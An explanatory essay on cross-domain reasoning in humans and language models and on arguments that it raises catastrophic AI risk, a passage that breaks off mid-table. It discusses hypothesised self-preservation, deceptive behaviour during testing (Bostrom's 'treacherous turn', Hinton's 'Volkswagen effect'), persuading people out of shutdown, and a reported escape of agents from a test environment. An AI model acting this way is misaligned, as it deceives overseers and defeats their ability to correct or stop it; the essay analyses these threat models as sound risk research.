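# Reasoning across domains in general AI systems, and the argument that it raises catastrophic risk

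## What does it mean to carry reasoning from one domain to another?

Cross-domain reasoning is the use of facts or methods from one field to solve a problem in another. People do it when they model a fastener on a seed burr, or use equations from epidemiology to predict the spread of a computer worm. Large language models, which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text, have some knowledge of nearly every field, so researchers have asked whether they can do it too. The answer matters to the debate on AI risk because some people who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe assume a system that can reason in fields where nobody trained it. They argue that such a system might gain abilities suddenly and act in situations where nobody had tested its behaviour. Psychologists began to study this ability in humans more than a century ago, and most of the useful terms come from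 their work.

### Transfer, analogy and recombination

A domain is a set of problems with its own facts and methods, such as number theory, cell biology or contract law. Transfer means using what one has learned in one domain to do better in another. Near transfer is between similar domains. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist*, give the examples of a Samsung owner who starts using an iPhone and a cook who goes from spaghetti bolognese to chicken pasta. Far transfer is between domains with little in common, such as Latin and mathematics. Researchers have no agreed measure of how far apart two domains are, which causes much of the disagreement over far transfer.

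An analogy matches two situations whose parts differ but whose relations are the same. In The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, the psychologist Keith Holyoak illustrates this with a proverb in which two dogs fight over a bone while a third runs off with it. Two companies that go into debt competing for customers, and so let a rival overtake them both, are in the same position as the two fighting dogs.

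Recombination is broader than analogy because it includes any new idea made by joining existing ones, whether or not they are analogous. The invention of Velcro was recombination by analogy. As Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) retell it in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, the Swiss engineer George de Mestral put burrs from his dog's fur under a microscope in 1941, saw hooks catching on loops, and built a fastener that worked the same way. Other recombinations don't use analogy. A camera phone joins two devices that have no structure in common, and the information scientist Don Swanson chained facts together to link medical literatures that did not cite each other.

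People often conflate three abilities under the term "cross-domain reasoning." The first is breadth. A person or a program can know both epidemiology and computer networking without connecting them. The second is applying a method from one field in another once somebody has pointed out the match. An epidemiologist who hears that a computer worm behaves like an infection can write down equations for its spread. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) gives a machine example, in which a model instructed to look for analogies paired a drug implant with a leaking underground tank and proposed using groundwater-pollution software for the drug. The third is noticing the match without being told, as when the epidemiologist looks at a log of infected machines and thinks of measles.

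### Structure mapping: the solar system and the atom

The standard account of how an analogy works comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) treats a person's knowledge of a domain as a set of objects and statements about them. A statement about a single object, such as "the sun is yellow", is an attribute. A statement that links two or more objects, such as "the planet revolves around the sun", is a relation. Higher-order relations link whole statements, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve. The familiar domain is called the base, and the one that needs explaining is called the target.

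Her main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system. The hearer pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron. The hearer then ignores the attributes of the sun and planet and tries to apply the relations between them to the nucleus and electron.

| Statement about the solar system | Kind | What becomes of it in the atom |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | Attribute | Dropped |
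| The sun is hotter than the planet | Isolated relation | Dropped |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Connected relation | The nucleus is more massive than the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Connected relation | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve | Higher-order relation | The nucleus's attraction causes the electron to revolve |

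The odd line in the table is the one about heat. "Hotter than" is a relation of exactly the same form as "more massive than", and yet nobody who hears the analogy concludes that the nucleus is hot. Gentner explains this with what she calls the systematicity principle: people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution form such a system in the base, because one set of equations ties them together:

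F = GMm/R² = ma = MA

Here F is the force, G the gravitational constant, M and m the masses of the sun and planet, R the distance between them, and A and a their accelerations. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would circle it. Temperature is not part of this pattern. In the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the force law, and the rest of the pattern is the same.

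Carrying reasoning across domains lets people infer things they haven't been told about the new domain. Someone who has heard that the electron circles the nucleus, but not why, can carry over the causal statement from the base domain and conclude that an attraction holds the electron in place.

Gentner also distinguishes analogy from literal similarity and abstraction. In a literal similarity, such as a comparison of our solar system with another star's, both attributes and relations carry over. In an abstraction, such as "the atom is a central force system", the base has no attributes like colour or temperature to discard, because it consists only of relations. People may move from literal similarity to analogy to abstraction as they learn. Gentner and her colleague Ken Forbus informally observed one man trying to understand how water flows through a narrowing pipe. He began with water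 in a hose, went on to trains changing speed and balls hitting walls, and arrived at the general law that pressure falls where velocity rises.

The mapping rules depend only on the form of the statements, so they can produce false conclusions as easily as true ones. Gentner accepts this and treats the plausibility of the result as a separate matter for the hearer to judge. Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system was a good analogy by every rule of the theory, but it still had to be checked against the physics of the atom, and it failed some of those checks. Classical physics predicts that an orbiting electron, unlike a planet, radiates its energy away and falls into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second. Physicists eventually gave up the orbits for quantum mechanics.

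### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments on whether people can use a distant analogy start from a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor must treat a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in, and weaker rays will harm neither. One good answer, which few people find, is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

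Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same structure as the puzzle before they tried to solve it. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Roads run out from it like spokes, and each is mined so that a large force will set off the mines but a small one won't. The general splits his army into small groups and sends one down each road, and they all arrive together.

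In one experiment, 50 students worked on the puzzle without a story, and 8% of them came up with the converging rays. Another 47 read the fortress story and were given a hint that it might help, and 76% of them found the solution, counting incomplete versions. In a variant of the story, the general splits his army to stage a parade, so the solution is the same but the problem is different. With that version, 49% succeeded. A closer structural match helped more, but even a partial match helped a good deal.

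A later experiment removed the hint for some students. Twenty-seven students memorised three stories, including the fortress story, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried to solve the radiation problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, 11 (92%) solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 (20%) who were not told. Two of those three gave only partial answers and reported that they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps one student in fifteen noticed the analogy. Memory did not explain the difference, since students in the two groups recalled about the same amount of the fortress story, 32 and 34 of its 43 statements.

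Dropping the two irrelevant stories helped somewhat. In a final experiment, 41% of the students who had memorised only the fortress story solved the problem unprompted, and another 35% solved it after a hint. Students who had spent ten minutes on the problem before reading the story were no better at seeing its relevance. Pedone (2001) summarises the results of this study and a follow-up by the same pair as about 10% of students solving the problem with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and another 50% after a hint.

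Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that to succeed before the hint, a person must both notice the analogy and apply it, while after the hint they only have to apply it. The difference between the two success rates is therefore a rough measure of how many people could apply the analogy but didn't notice it. It is rough because the groups were small, the results came from a single puzzle, and, as Gick and Holyoak suggest, a memory test may lead people to remember a story's wording at the expense of its point. The direction of the effect has held up, though, and Bauernschmidt replicated it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

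Gentner argues that noticing is so much harder because people are most easily reminded of things by resemblance between objects, which doesn't help when the objects have nothing in common, as with a tumour and a fortress. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this explanation. People read about a hawk who stops a hunter's attacks by giving him some of her feathers. A later story about an eagle and a sportsman reminded them of it more readily than one about a small country that stops a neighbour's missile attacks by offering to sell it computers, although they judged the story about the country to be the sounder match. Expertise seems to help. When researchers asked people what a floating balloon is like, novices tended to name other things in the air, such as kites and leaves, while expert geoscientists mostly named other cases of something light rising through something denser.

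The same experiments show that analogies can also mislead. In one version of Gick and Holyoak's story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Of the students who read it, 80% proposed something like surgery to clear a path for the rays, compared with 43% of the other students, although the problem rules out operating. Even a good analogy can keep people from thinking of other solutions. Among students who read no story, 28% thought of shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who read the fortress story.

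Holyoak has since applied the distinction between solving and noticing analogies to machines. He told The MIT Press Reader that language models solve the analogy problems people give them about as well as college students do, but that no AI had yet noticed an analogy that advanced knowledge without being prompted. The interview predates the AI discoveries of 2026.

### Is far transfer common in people?

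The debate goes back to 1901, when the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles and then tested them on other shapes. In all but one case, practice helped less with the new shapes than with similar rectangles. They concluded that training on one task improves performance on another only to the extent that the two share identical elements, a view later writers call the common-elements theory. On this theory, transfer should be common between similar tasks (near transfer) and rare between dissimilar ones (far transfer).

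Sala and Gobet tested that prediction against studies in which children learned chess or music or trained their working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds. Chess players score about half a standard deviation (the usual unit for the spread of scores) higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but that may simply be because able people take up chess. In the pooled experiments on music lessons, children who took lessons gained 0.25 standard deviations more than children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 more than children who did some other new activity. For memory training, the corresponding gains were 0.18 and 0.05. Sala and Gobet attribute most of the apparent far transfer to the excitement and expectations that go with any new programme. They still found near transfer when they compared memory training with another new activity, as it improved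 performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations.

A larger analysis by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined earlier meta-analyses across age groups and added video games and exercise games. After correcting for placebo effects and the tendency to publish mainly positive findings, it estimated the far-transfer effect at zero. Bigand and Tillmann dispute this for music. In *Near and far transfer*, they reanalyzed the data from a later analysis by Sala and Gobet and found a significant effect. They objected that the original analysis left out near-transfer gains for the music pupils but included them for the comparison groups.

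Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, think the question as usually put has no single answer. Studies of "far transfer" differ in what they ask people to carry over, such as a specific procedure or a general principle, and in how much they change the subject matter, place, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and medium. They count nine such dimensions and argue that averaging across them combines results that aren't comparable. They find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but no evidence either way for many of the most important combinations of dimensions.

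The training studies and the radiation problem experiments seem compatible because they test different things. The training studies test whether practice in one activity makes people generally sharper, and it seems to do so very little, if at all. Gick and Holyoak found that people can use one particular structure in a new setting, usually after a hint. A child whose arithmetic gains nothing from chess lessons might still use an idea from chess elsewhere. Detterman (1993), one of the firmest sceptics of transfer, acknowledges that the history of civilisation looks like a long series of old principles turned to new uses, which is a puzzle for his view. But even if individuals very rarely notice such uses unprompted, this can matter a great deal to a society because each use has to be noticed only once, as when de Mestral got the idea for Velcro from burrs.

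### How a language model learns, and what "general" means

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the average of

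−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

which is zero for a perfect guess and grows as the model gives the right token less probability. The text ranges over medicine, law, computer code and much else, and a model cannot predict it well without picking up a good deal about each. Liu and colleagues note that this gives a model two of the things that support analogy in people: wide knowledge, and the relational vocabulary of ordinary language, which turns up in one field after another.

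After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training. They first train the model on examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, these are scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, a second model that imitates those raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to work through long problems in steps and to instill much of the conduct they want, including refusing to help with dangerous requests.

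A narrow AI system does one kind of job, such as playing chess or, in AlphaFold's case, predicting the shapes of proteins. It can be very good at that job, and chess engines have beaten the best human players for decades. A general system can learn and perform tasks across most domains, though the difference between narrow and general is one of degree. A wide range of skills does not by itself show that a system carries reasoning from one domain to another. A model may be good at both tax law and chemistry simply because its training covered both. To show transfer, it would have to solve a kind of problem that its training left out, or find a link between two fields that nobody had written down.

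## How does the argument run from this ability to catastrophe?

One family of arguments for AI catastrophe depends on transfer, meaning that a general AI system applies what it learned in one domain to others. Many other arguments don't depend on transfer, such as those that start from misuse by criminals or an arms race between countries. Proponents have worded the transfer argument in different ways since 2008, but most versions can be summarized as four premises and a conclusion. Evidence can help answer questions about each of these.

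| | Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general AI system can carry reasoning from one domain to another. | Can language models recognise the same structure in distant domains? |
| 2 | This transfer lets it master fields in which nobody trained it. | Does improvement in one domain spread to others? Have AI systems made discoveries by joining distant fields? |
| 3 | Mastery of many fields brings rapid gains in ability and power. | Does the human case show that general reasoning brings sudden power? Would joining fields make progress accelerate? |
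| 4 | The system's alignment does not extend as far as its abilities. | Do goals and restraints carry over as far as abilities do? |
| 5 | So people may lose control of it. | Would keeping AI systems narrow lower the risk? |

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals and keeps to the limits its developers intended. People lose control of a system when they can no longer correct it, restrain it or shut it down. Losing control is not necessarily catastrophic, since a system that nobody can shut down might do nothing harmful. Proponents usually also assume that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a system with the wrong goals would tend to compete with people whatever those goals were.

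After the second step, the argument splits into two branches. On the speed branch, mastery of many fields brings a rapid rise in power. On the control branch, the system's goals and restraints fail when transfer takes it into situations where nobody has tested them. Either can happen without the other. If a system mastered biology, finance and engineering within a month but kept every restraint its developers gave it, the world would change quickly and whoever gave the system its orders would hold a dangerous amount of power, but people could still switch it off. If abilities instead spread over twenty years and the intended goals didn't carry over to new situations, people might hand over more and more decisions to systems whose aims differ from theirs, and eventually be unable to take those decisions back. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control of this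 kind in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019).

Evidence that AI progress will be gradual therefore counts against the speed branch but does little to weaken the control branch. Proponents worry most about the two together, because rapid progress leaves little time to notice and fix an alignment failure. Nate Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the case where an AI's abilities spread to many new domains but its alignment does not.

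### Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence

The oldest part of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, an essay of 28 October 2008. Optimization means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in a system's preferences. It is cross-domain if the system can do it in many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones, and efficient if it uses few resources.

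Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. Yudkowsky wrote that a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. The person has no instinct for either task but can apply a structure from one domain to another. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is like the bee and the beaver because it could only play chess. Evolution produced both animals, so it works across domains, but only through millions of real experiments on living things, so Yudkowsky rates its intelligence very low.

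His examples of conflict connect the definition to control. A tiger will follow a person who runs and wait below one who climbs a tree, but it has no defence against poisoned meat. Kasparov could easily have beaten Deep Blue by kicking the computer off the table. In both cases, the side that can reason across more domains can win with a move the other cannot consider. In a later example from Yudkowsky, the machine has this advantage. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, could choose only among legal moves. A general system with the same aim might learn that its human opponent needs sleep and that phones wake people, and arrange a call in the middle of the night. Designers of a Go program don't think to forbid phone calls. More generally, restraints designed for one domain may not block routes through others.

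Yudkowsky also wanted to measure optimization. He counts it in bits, according to how rare an equally good outcome is:

bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes that are at least as good)

A system that achieves an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities scores 10 bits. When Yudkowsky defended this measure in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a commenter named Toby tried it on two tasks. One is to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The other is to output ten million binary digits that play as a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although the song seems much harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that the repeated digit looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that produces it. For something guessing blindly, the song would be easier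 to produce.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the other half of the definition, saying that dividing optimization by resources made little sense to him. He suggested working out how a system's output on each task changes with each of its inputs, as economists do for firms. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admits that the division is "handwaving" and that he may have to settle for ranking some minds above others without assigning them numbers. This is awkward for the speed branch, which concerns how fast intelligence rises, because without an agreed scale, two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether its intelligence rose suddenly or gradually.

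A definition also can't show that machines will come to fit it. Whether they will depends on how much the mental work in one field overlaps with the work in another. Yudkowsky gives an example of each extreme. Driving a red car takes the same skills as driving a blue one, so a developer would need to make a deliberate effort to build a system that could do only one of them. Superhuman Go turned out to need no general ability. The dispute over the first two steps is about where a pair like engineering and human psychology falls between these extremes. If the skills for the two fields overlap as much as those for driving the two cars, a lab that sets out to build a system that excels at engineering will also get one that is good at manipulating people.

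### From a definition to a forecast

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, based a forecast on Yudkowsky's definition. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. A digital mind could run on more hardware than fits in a skull, copy itself and edit its own code, and one that was better than people at designing AI could start a loop of improvement. Breadth matters most at the end of their argument, where machines that surpassed people in science, manufacturing, strategy and social skill all at once would leave people with nothing to bargain with, much as chimpanzees cannot negotiate with humans. Muehlhauser and Salamon combine the two branches of the argument. In their account, self-improvement makes AI advance quickly, and control fails because nobody knows how to state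 human values precisely enough to build them in.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which excludes chess programs however well they play. He defines general intelligence as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. He also proposes a mechanism by which general reasoning could produce a sudden jump in capability even if the work behind it progressed steadily.

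A system might have two parts, one with specialised techniques and one that reasons generally, and always use whichever gives the better answer. If the specialised part stays at 60 out of 100 while the general part starts at 10 and gains 10 points a month, the whole system scores 60 for five months, and an observer concludes that progress has stalled. The general part then overtakes the specialised one, and the system's score rises by 10 points a month although the pace of work hasn't changed. The scenario is coherent, but the rise is surprising only to someone who tracks just the combined score. Developers who tested the general part separately would have seen it improve steadily from the start.

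Bostrom names six tasks at which superhuman skill would matter strategically: improving intelligence, planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. He argues that a system that was superhuman only at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other five skills. So the third step of the argument requires a system to master only a few fields that would help it master others.

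Bostrom also gives a reason why good behaviour in tests might be weak evidence of alignment. A weak system with unwanted goals has a motive to cooperate, because people would correct it or shut it down if it didn't. Once it is strong enough to resist, it loses that motive. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". It requires the system to understand its own situation and plan around the people testing it, abilities that could develop without anyone training them on purpose.

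### Ngo's two kinds of system

Bostrom, like Muehlhauser and Salamon, mostly assumes that an advanced AI will be general. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asks how it would become general. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), he contrasts two approaches. In the task-based approach, developers train a system separately for each task, so it may end up good at many tasks without being able to take on a new one. Ngo compares this with electricity, which can power almost anything, but only after someone has designed a device for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns skills broad enough to handle new tasks with little or no training on them. His early example is OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned to predict text and turned out to be capable of other language tasks too.

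Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well where training data is plentiful, as in driving. It is harder to apply to a job like running a company, because a chief executive's decisions take years to play out and a developer can't let a system learn by trial and error on millions of real companies. A system that does the job well will probably have learned to think in other settings and applied that skill to running a company. Ngo cites humans as a precedent, since they can run companies even though they didn't evolve to do so.

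Ngo's text makes the first two steps of the argument easier to test than other texts in this tradition do, because the two approaches lead to different expectations. If AI systems become highly skilled only in fields where developers have trained them heavily, abilities should arrive field by field, and developers would have some idea of what a system could do before releasing it. If skill comes mostly from generalisation, a system may have abilities that nobody looked for. Today's language models combine the two approaches. A model's programming skill comes partly from broad pretraining and partly from reinforcement learning on huge numbers of programming tasks, so we cannot tell from a high programming score how much of that skill is transfer.

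Ngo's own argument for catastrophe, which he calls the second species argument, has four parts. People build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs act autonomously in pursuit of large-scale goals, the goals conflict with human ones, and the AIs end up in control of humanity's future. Generality makes the AIs capable, but Ngo treats whether they will have goals of their own as a separate question. The five-step version includes this question under "alignment" without stating it. A system might reason brilliantly across every field and still only answer what people ask it, in which case there would be much less autonomous behavior for its developers to lose control of.

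### Hinton's compost heap

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has done much to bring analogy into the public debate. He repeated his favourite example in February 2026 on the StarTalk podcast episode *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton* (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). When the host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked whether AI could come up with a new theory of the universe, Hinton said he thought it would. He recalled asking GPT-4, which had no access to the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Its answer was that the energies and timescales are very different, but that a hotter heap generates heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons generates neutrons faster.

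The physics bears this out, and the match goes further than the answer Hinton reports.

| | Compost heap | Atom bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Heat | Free neutrons |
| Where it comes from | Microbes digesting plant matter | Uranium or plutonium nuclei splitting |
| Why more leads to more | Warm microbes work faster and give off more heat | Each split releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei |
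| How it drains away | Through the surface | Through the surface |
| Rough time to double | A day | Ten billionths of a second |
| What stops it | The heat kills the microbes | The explosion scatters the fuel |

In both cases the quantity that builds up, x, follows roughly the same equation while it is growing:

dx/dt = (g − l)x, so x(t) = x₀e^((g − l)t)

For the heap, x is its extra warmth over the surroundings, and for the bomb it is the number of free neutrons. Each unit of x produces more at rate g and is lost at rate l, so x grows exponentially if g is larger than l and dies away if g is smaller. Production depends on volume and loss on surface, so size decides which happens. A handful of compost stays cool, and a small enough lump of uranium does not explode. The heap and the bomb differ in how far the growth can run. The heap's extra warmth doubles a few times before its microbes die.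 In the bomb, about eighty doublings take a single neutron to 10²⁴, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium, in less than a millionth of a second.

In Gentner's terms, the analogy drops the smell of the heap and the metal of the bomb and keeps the causal relation, in which more of something produces still more of it. Hinton takes the answer as evidence of understanding because GPT-4 had, by his estimate, only about a trillion connections in which to store an enormous amount of knowledge. Storing the pattern of a chain reaction once, and using it for compost, bombs and anything else that behaves the same way, takes less space than storing every fact separately. On this view, a model finds analogies as a by-product of compression. Because one model learns from nearly every field, it may hold analogies that no specialist has had occasion to see. Hinton regards such analogies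 as a source of much creativity, which is why he is confident about new theories.

The inference from one answer to coming superiority has some weak points. Hinton supplied the pair himself, so the model only had to explain the match, whereas most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to notice one. The pair may also be closer in the model's training text than it seems, since gardeners commonly say that a compost pile needs a "critical mass" to heat up, a phrase also used in nuclear physics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does*, objects more generally that two systems can produce similar outputs by different means. He was attacking Hinton's views on consciousness, but the point applies to understanding too. Compression does give some reason to expect a model to store shared structure, but finding out how much it stores,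 and how abstractly, requires experiments with analogies that nobody has written down.

Besides analogy, Hinton bases his belief that machines will overtake people on a difference between digital and biological intelligence. He told StarTalk that he became nervous in early 2023 at the thought that the digital kind might be better. People can save a network's connection strengths and run it again on other machines, but a person's knowledge is lost when their brain dies.

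He is much less committed than Bostrom or Muehlhauser and Salamon to the claim that AI will improve quickly. According to The Singju Post, he expects AI to become better than people at everything eventually, but one area at a time, and says nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway improvement. His fears mainly fall under the control branch. He says systems that can set themselves sub-goals soon adopt survival as one, because they can work out that they will achieve nothing if they cease to exist. They may also act dumb when they detect a test, which he calls the Volkswagen effect. And a system much cleverer than people could talk them out of switching it off, as an adult could take charge of a class of three-year-olds by promising free candy. Persuasion would get round the off switch, a physical restraint, through another domain, as the poisoned meat does.

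In an interview with The Guardian, as reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, Hinton said the chance of extinction is too high to accept, though he denied predicting it. He compared it to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board, and said people would get no second try if AI took over. He cited an incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's cybersecurity test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Because the test was of hacking, the incident is evidence about restraints failing more than about abilities transferring between domains. In 2025, Hinton told the interviewer Steven Bartlett that his best-known figure, a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes people out, was "just gut", according to a transcript by The Singju Post.

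### What the argument can do without

The risk argument does not depend on Hinton's belief that today's models are conscious, which he stated in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (2026), though critics sometimes treat that belief and his warnings as inseparable. None of the five steps mentions experience, so the argument is no weaker if Marcus is right about consciousness. A chess program beats people without anyone supposing that it enjoys winning, and a system that planned across many fields could be just as hard to stop without experiencing anything.

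The system doesn't need to be malicious, either. The imagined Go system wakes its opponent at night because it has a goal and a wide choice of means, and its designers forgot to rule this one out. People can use AI maliciously, but that is a separate danger, which exists even if the system does exactly what they tell it.

The argument does not require self-improvement, though readers might think it does because Muehlhauser, Salamon and Bostrom discuss it at length. Self-improvement would strengthen the speed branch, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue there. But a system could also gain power quickly without changing its own code, by learning new fields from old ones or because its developers ran a million copies of it. Ngo lists copying, copies learning from one another, and self-improvement as routes to superintelligence.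 The control branch does not depend on self-improvement, because a model whose weights never change after release can still end up in a situation its developers never tested and pursue goals there that they did not intend.

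## Does the human case show that general reasoning brings sudden power?

The human species is the one precedent for the third step of the argument, from mastery of many fields to a rapid gain in power. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs, while humans have built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon. Natural selection can't have fitted the brain to rocketry or algebra, because skill at them never led our ancestors to have more children.

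Proponents infer that rocketry, algebra and toolmaking must have a good deal of mental work in common, and that a fairly modest change to an ape's brain produced an ability that reaches all of them. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) quotes Nate Soares's version. Soares expects that an AI could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humanity reached the Moon without first spending many generations weeding out bad rocket engineers. (Soares also uses evolution to argue that goals fail to carry over, which is a separate question.)

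Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. Not much came of the first increase, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. If developers keep multiplying the size of their models, most of the increases might matter as little as the first, but one might bring a sudden jump in ability.

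The human case is better evidence that general reasoning brings broad ability than that it brings sudden power. People learn thousands of skills that no ancestor needed, so at least one kind of brain can learn many skills without separate preparation for each. But our species is around 300,000 years old, and farming is only about 12,000 years old. For most of that time, people with brains much like ours hunted and gathered. The rise of humans was abrupt on the timescale of evolution, but during nearly all of it, people would not have noticed any sudden change.

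### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known reply to the argument is Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's success in life has little to do with making technology, doing science or building up culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years, and once such skills became useful, they could improve very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful from the start, so Christiano expects them to adopt improvements in usefulness as these become available, and a very powerful AI to follow one that is only slightly worse. He still expects fast change by ordinary standards, and forecasts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

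Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended this reasoning with an imagined case in the discussion of Richard Ngo's essay *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*. Suppose Shah wants to be a great physicist and turns to abstract algebra only when a problem in relativity requires it. Because of his practice with physics, he would learn the algebra unusually fast. A graph would show a leap in his skill at algebra but not at physics, because he hadn't been trying to learn algebra before.

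Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which Yudkowsky goes through Christiano's essay passage by passage. He thinks chimpanzees are useless as engineers because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and more, and natural selection could not have trained an animal in each of these before nuclear plants existed. Brains selected for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people were enough, once people had invented and spread methods of thinking that required no further changes to the brain. Since natural selection works by adding a modest number of genes, Yudkowsky argues that if so many domains became accessible together, some small change to an ape's brain must make them all accessible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

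He also rejects the idea that a slightly worse design should have only a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery of the human brain, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Similarly, an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, it was close to being able to but still could not.

Yudkowsky seems right that small changes with very wide effects exist, but Christiano can accept this, since his own argument assumes that simple improvements to chimpanzees were available. They disagree about whether people who are looking for such changes will find them gradually. The history of apes offers little evidence on that, because nobody was looking. Yudkowsky grants that the training of systems like GPT-3 follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did. In 2021 he thought these systems were broad but shallower than a chimpanzee,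 and he expected that something deeper remained to be found.

Ngo tried to put numbers on the disagreement. He gave 50% to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and 30% to the claim that people will continually select for whatever makes AI more capable. Christiano needs both. If the two were independent, the chance that both are true would be

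0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

and a commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that with each further layer of argument about chimpanzees he became less sure that he was arguing about the right thing, which is a reasonable worry about this whole literature.

He bases his low figure for the second claim on the history of science. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in *Perceptrons* (1969), and the networks later became the basis of nearly all modern AI. Developers may also train a system on tasks that are easy to score, rather than directly on the skills they want, and hope that it develops those skills too, as happened with GPT-3. To that extent they are in the same position as evolution, and some abilities might appear suddenly because nobody was selecting for them directly.

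### How much of the jump was culture?

The jump in human power may have come from accumulated culture, the skills and knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to, rather than from individual brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that this culture is the main source of human power. He describes tests in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. He also describes how the European explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the people around them, but they ate the local nardoo plant without knowing all the steps needed to make it safe as a staple food.

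If Henrich is right, no single mind got from handaxes to rockets, so the human case is little evidence of what one very clever system could do alone. Proponents reply that chimpanzees raised in human homes don't become engineers, so something about the human brain must let it take in culture. They add that a language model isn't really alone, because it starts with a large part of humanity's written record.

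Culture could have taken off suddenly even if brains improved smoothly. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p and then passes it on to one other person. The expected number of people who ever have the skill, counting its inventor, is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

| Chance of copying correctly | Expected number of people in the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
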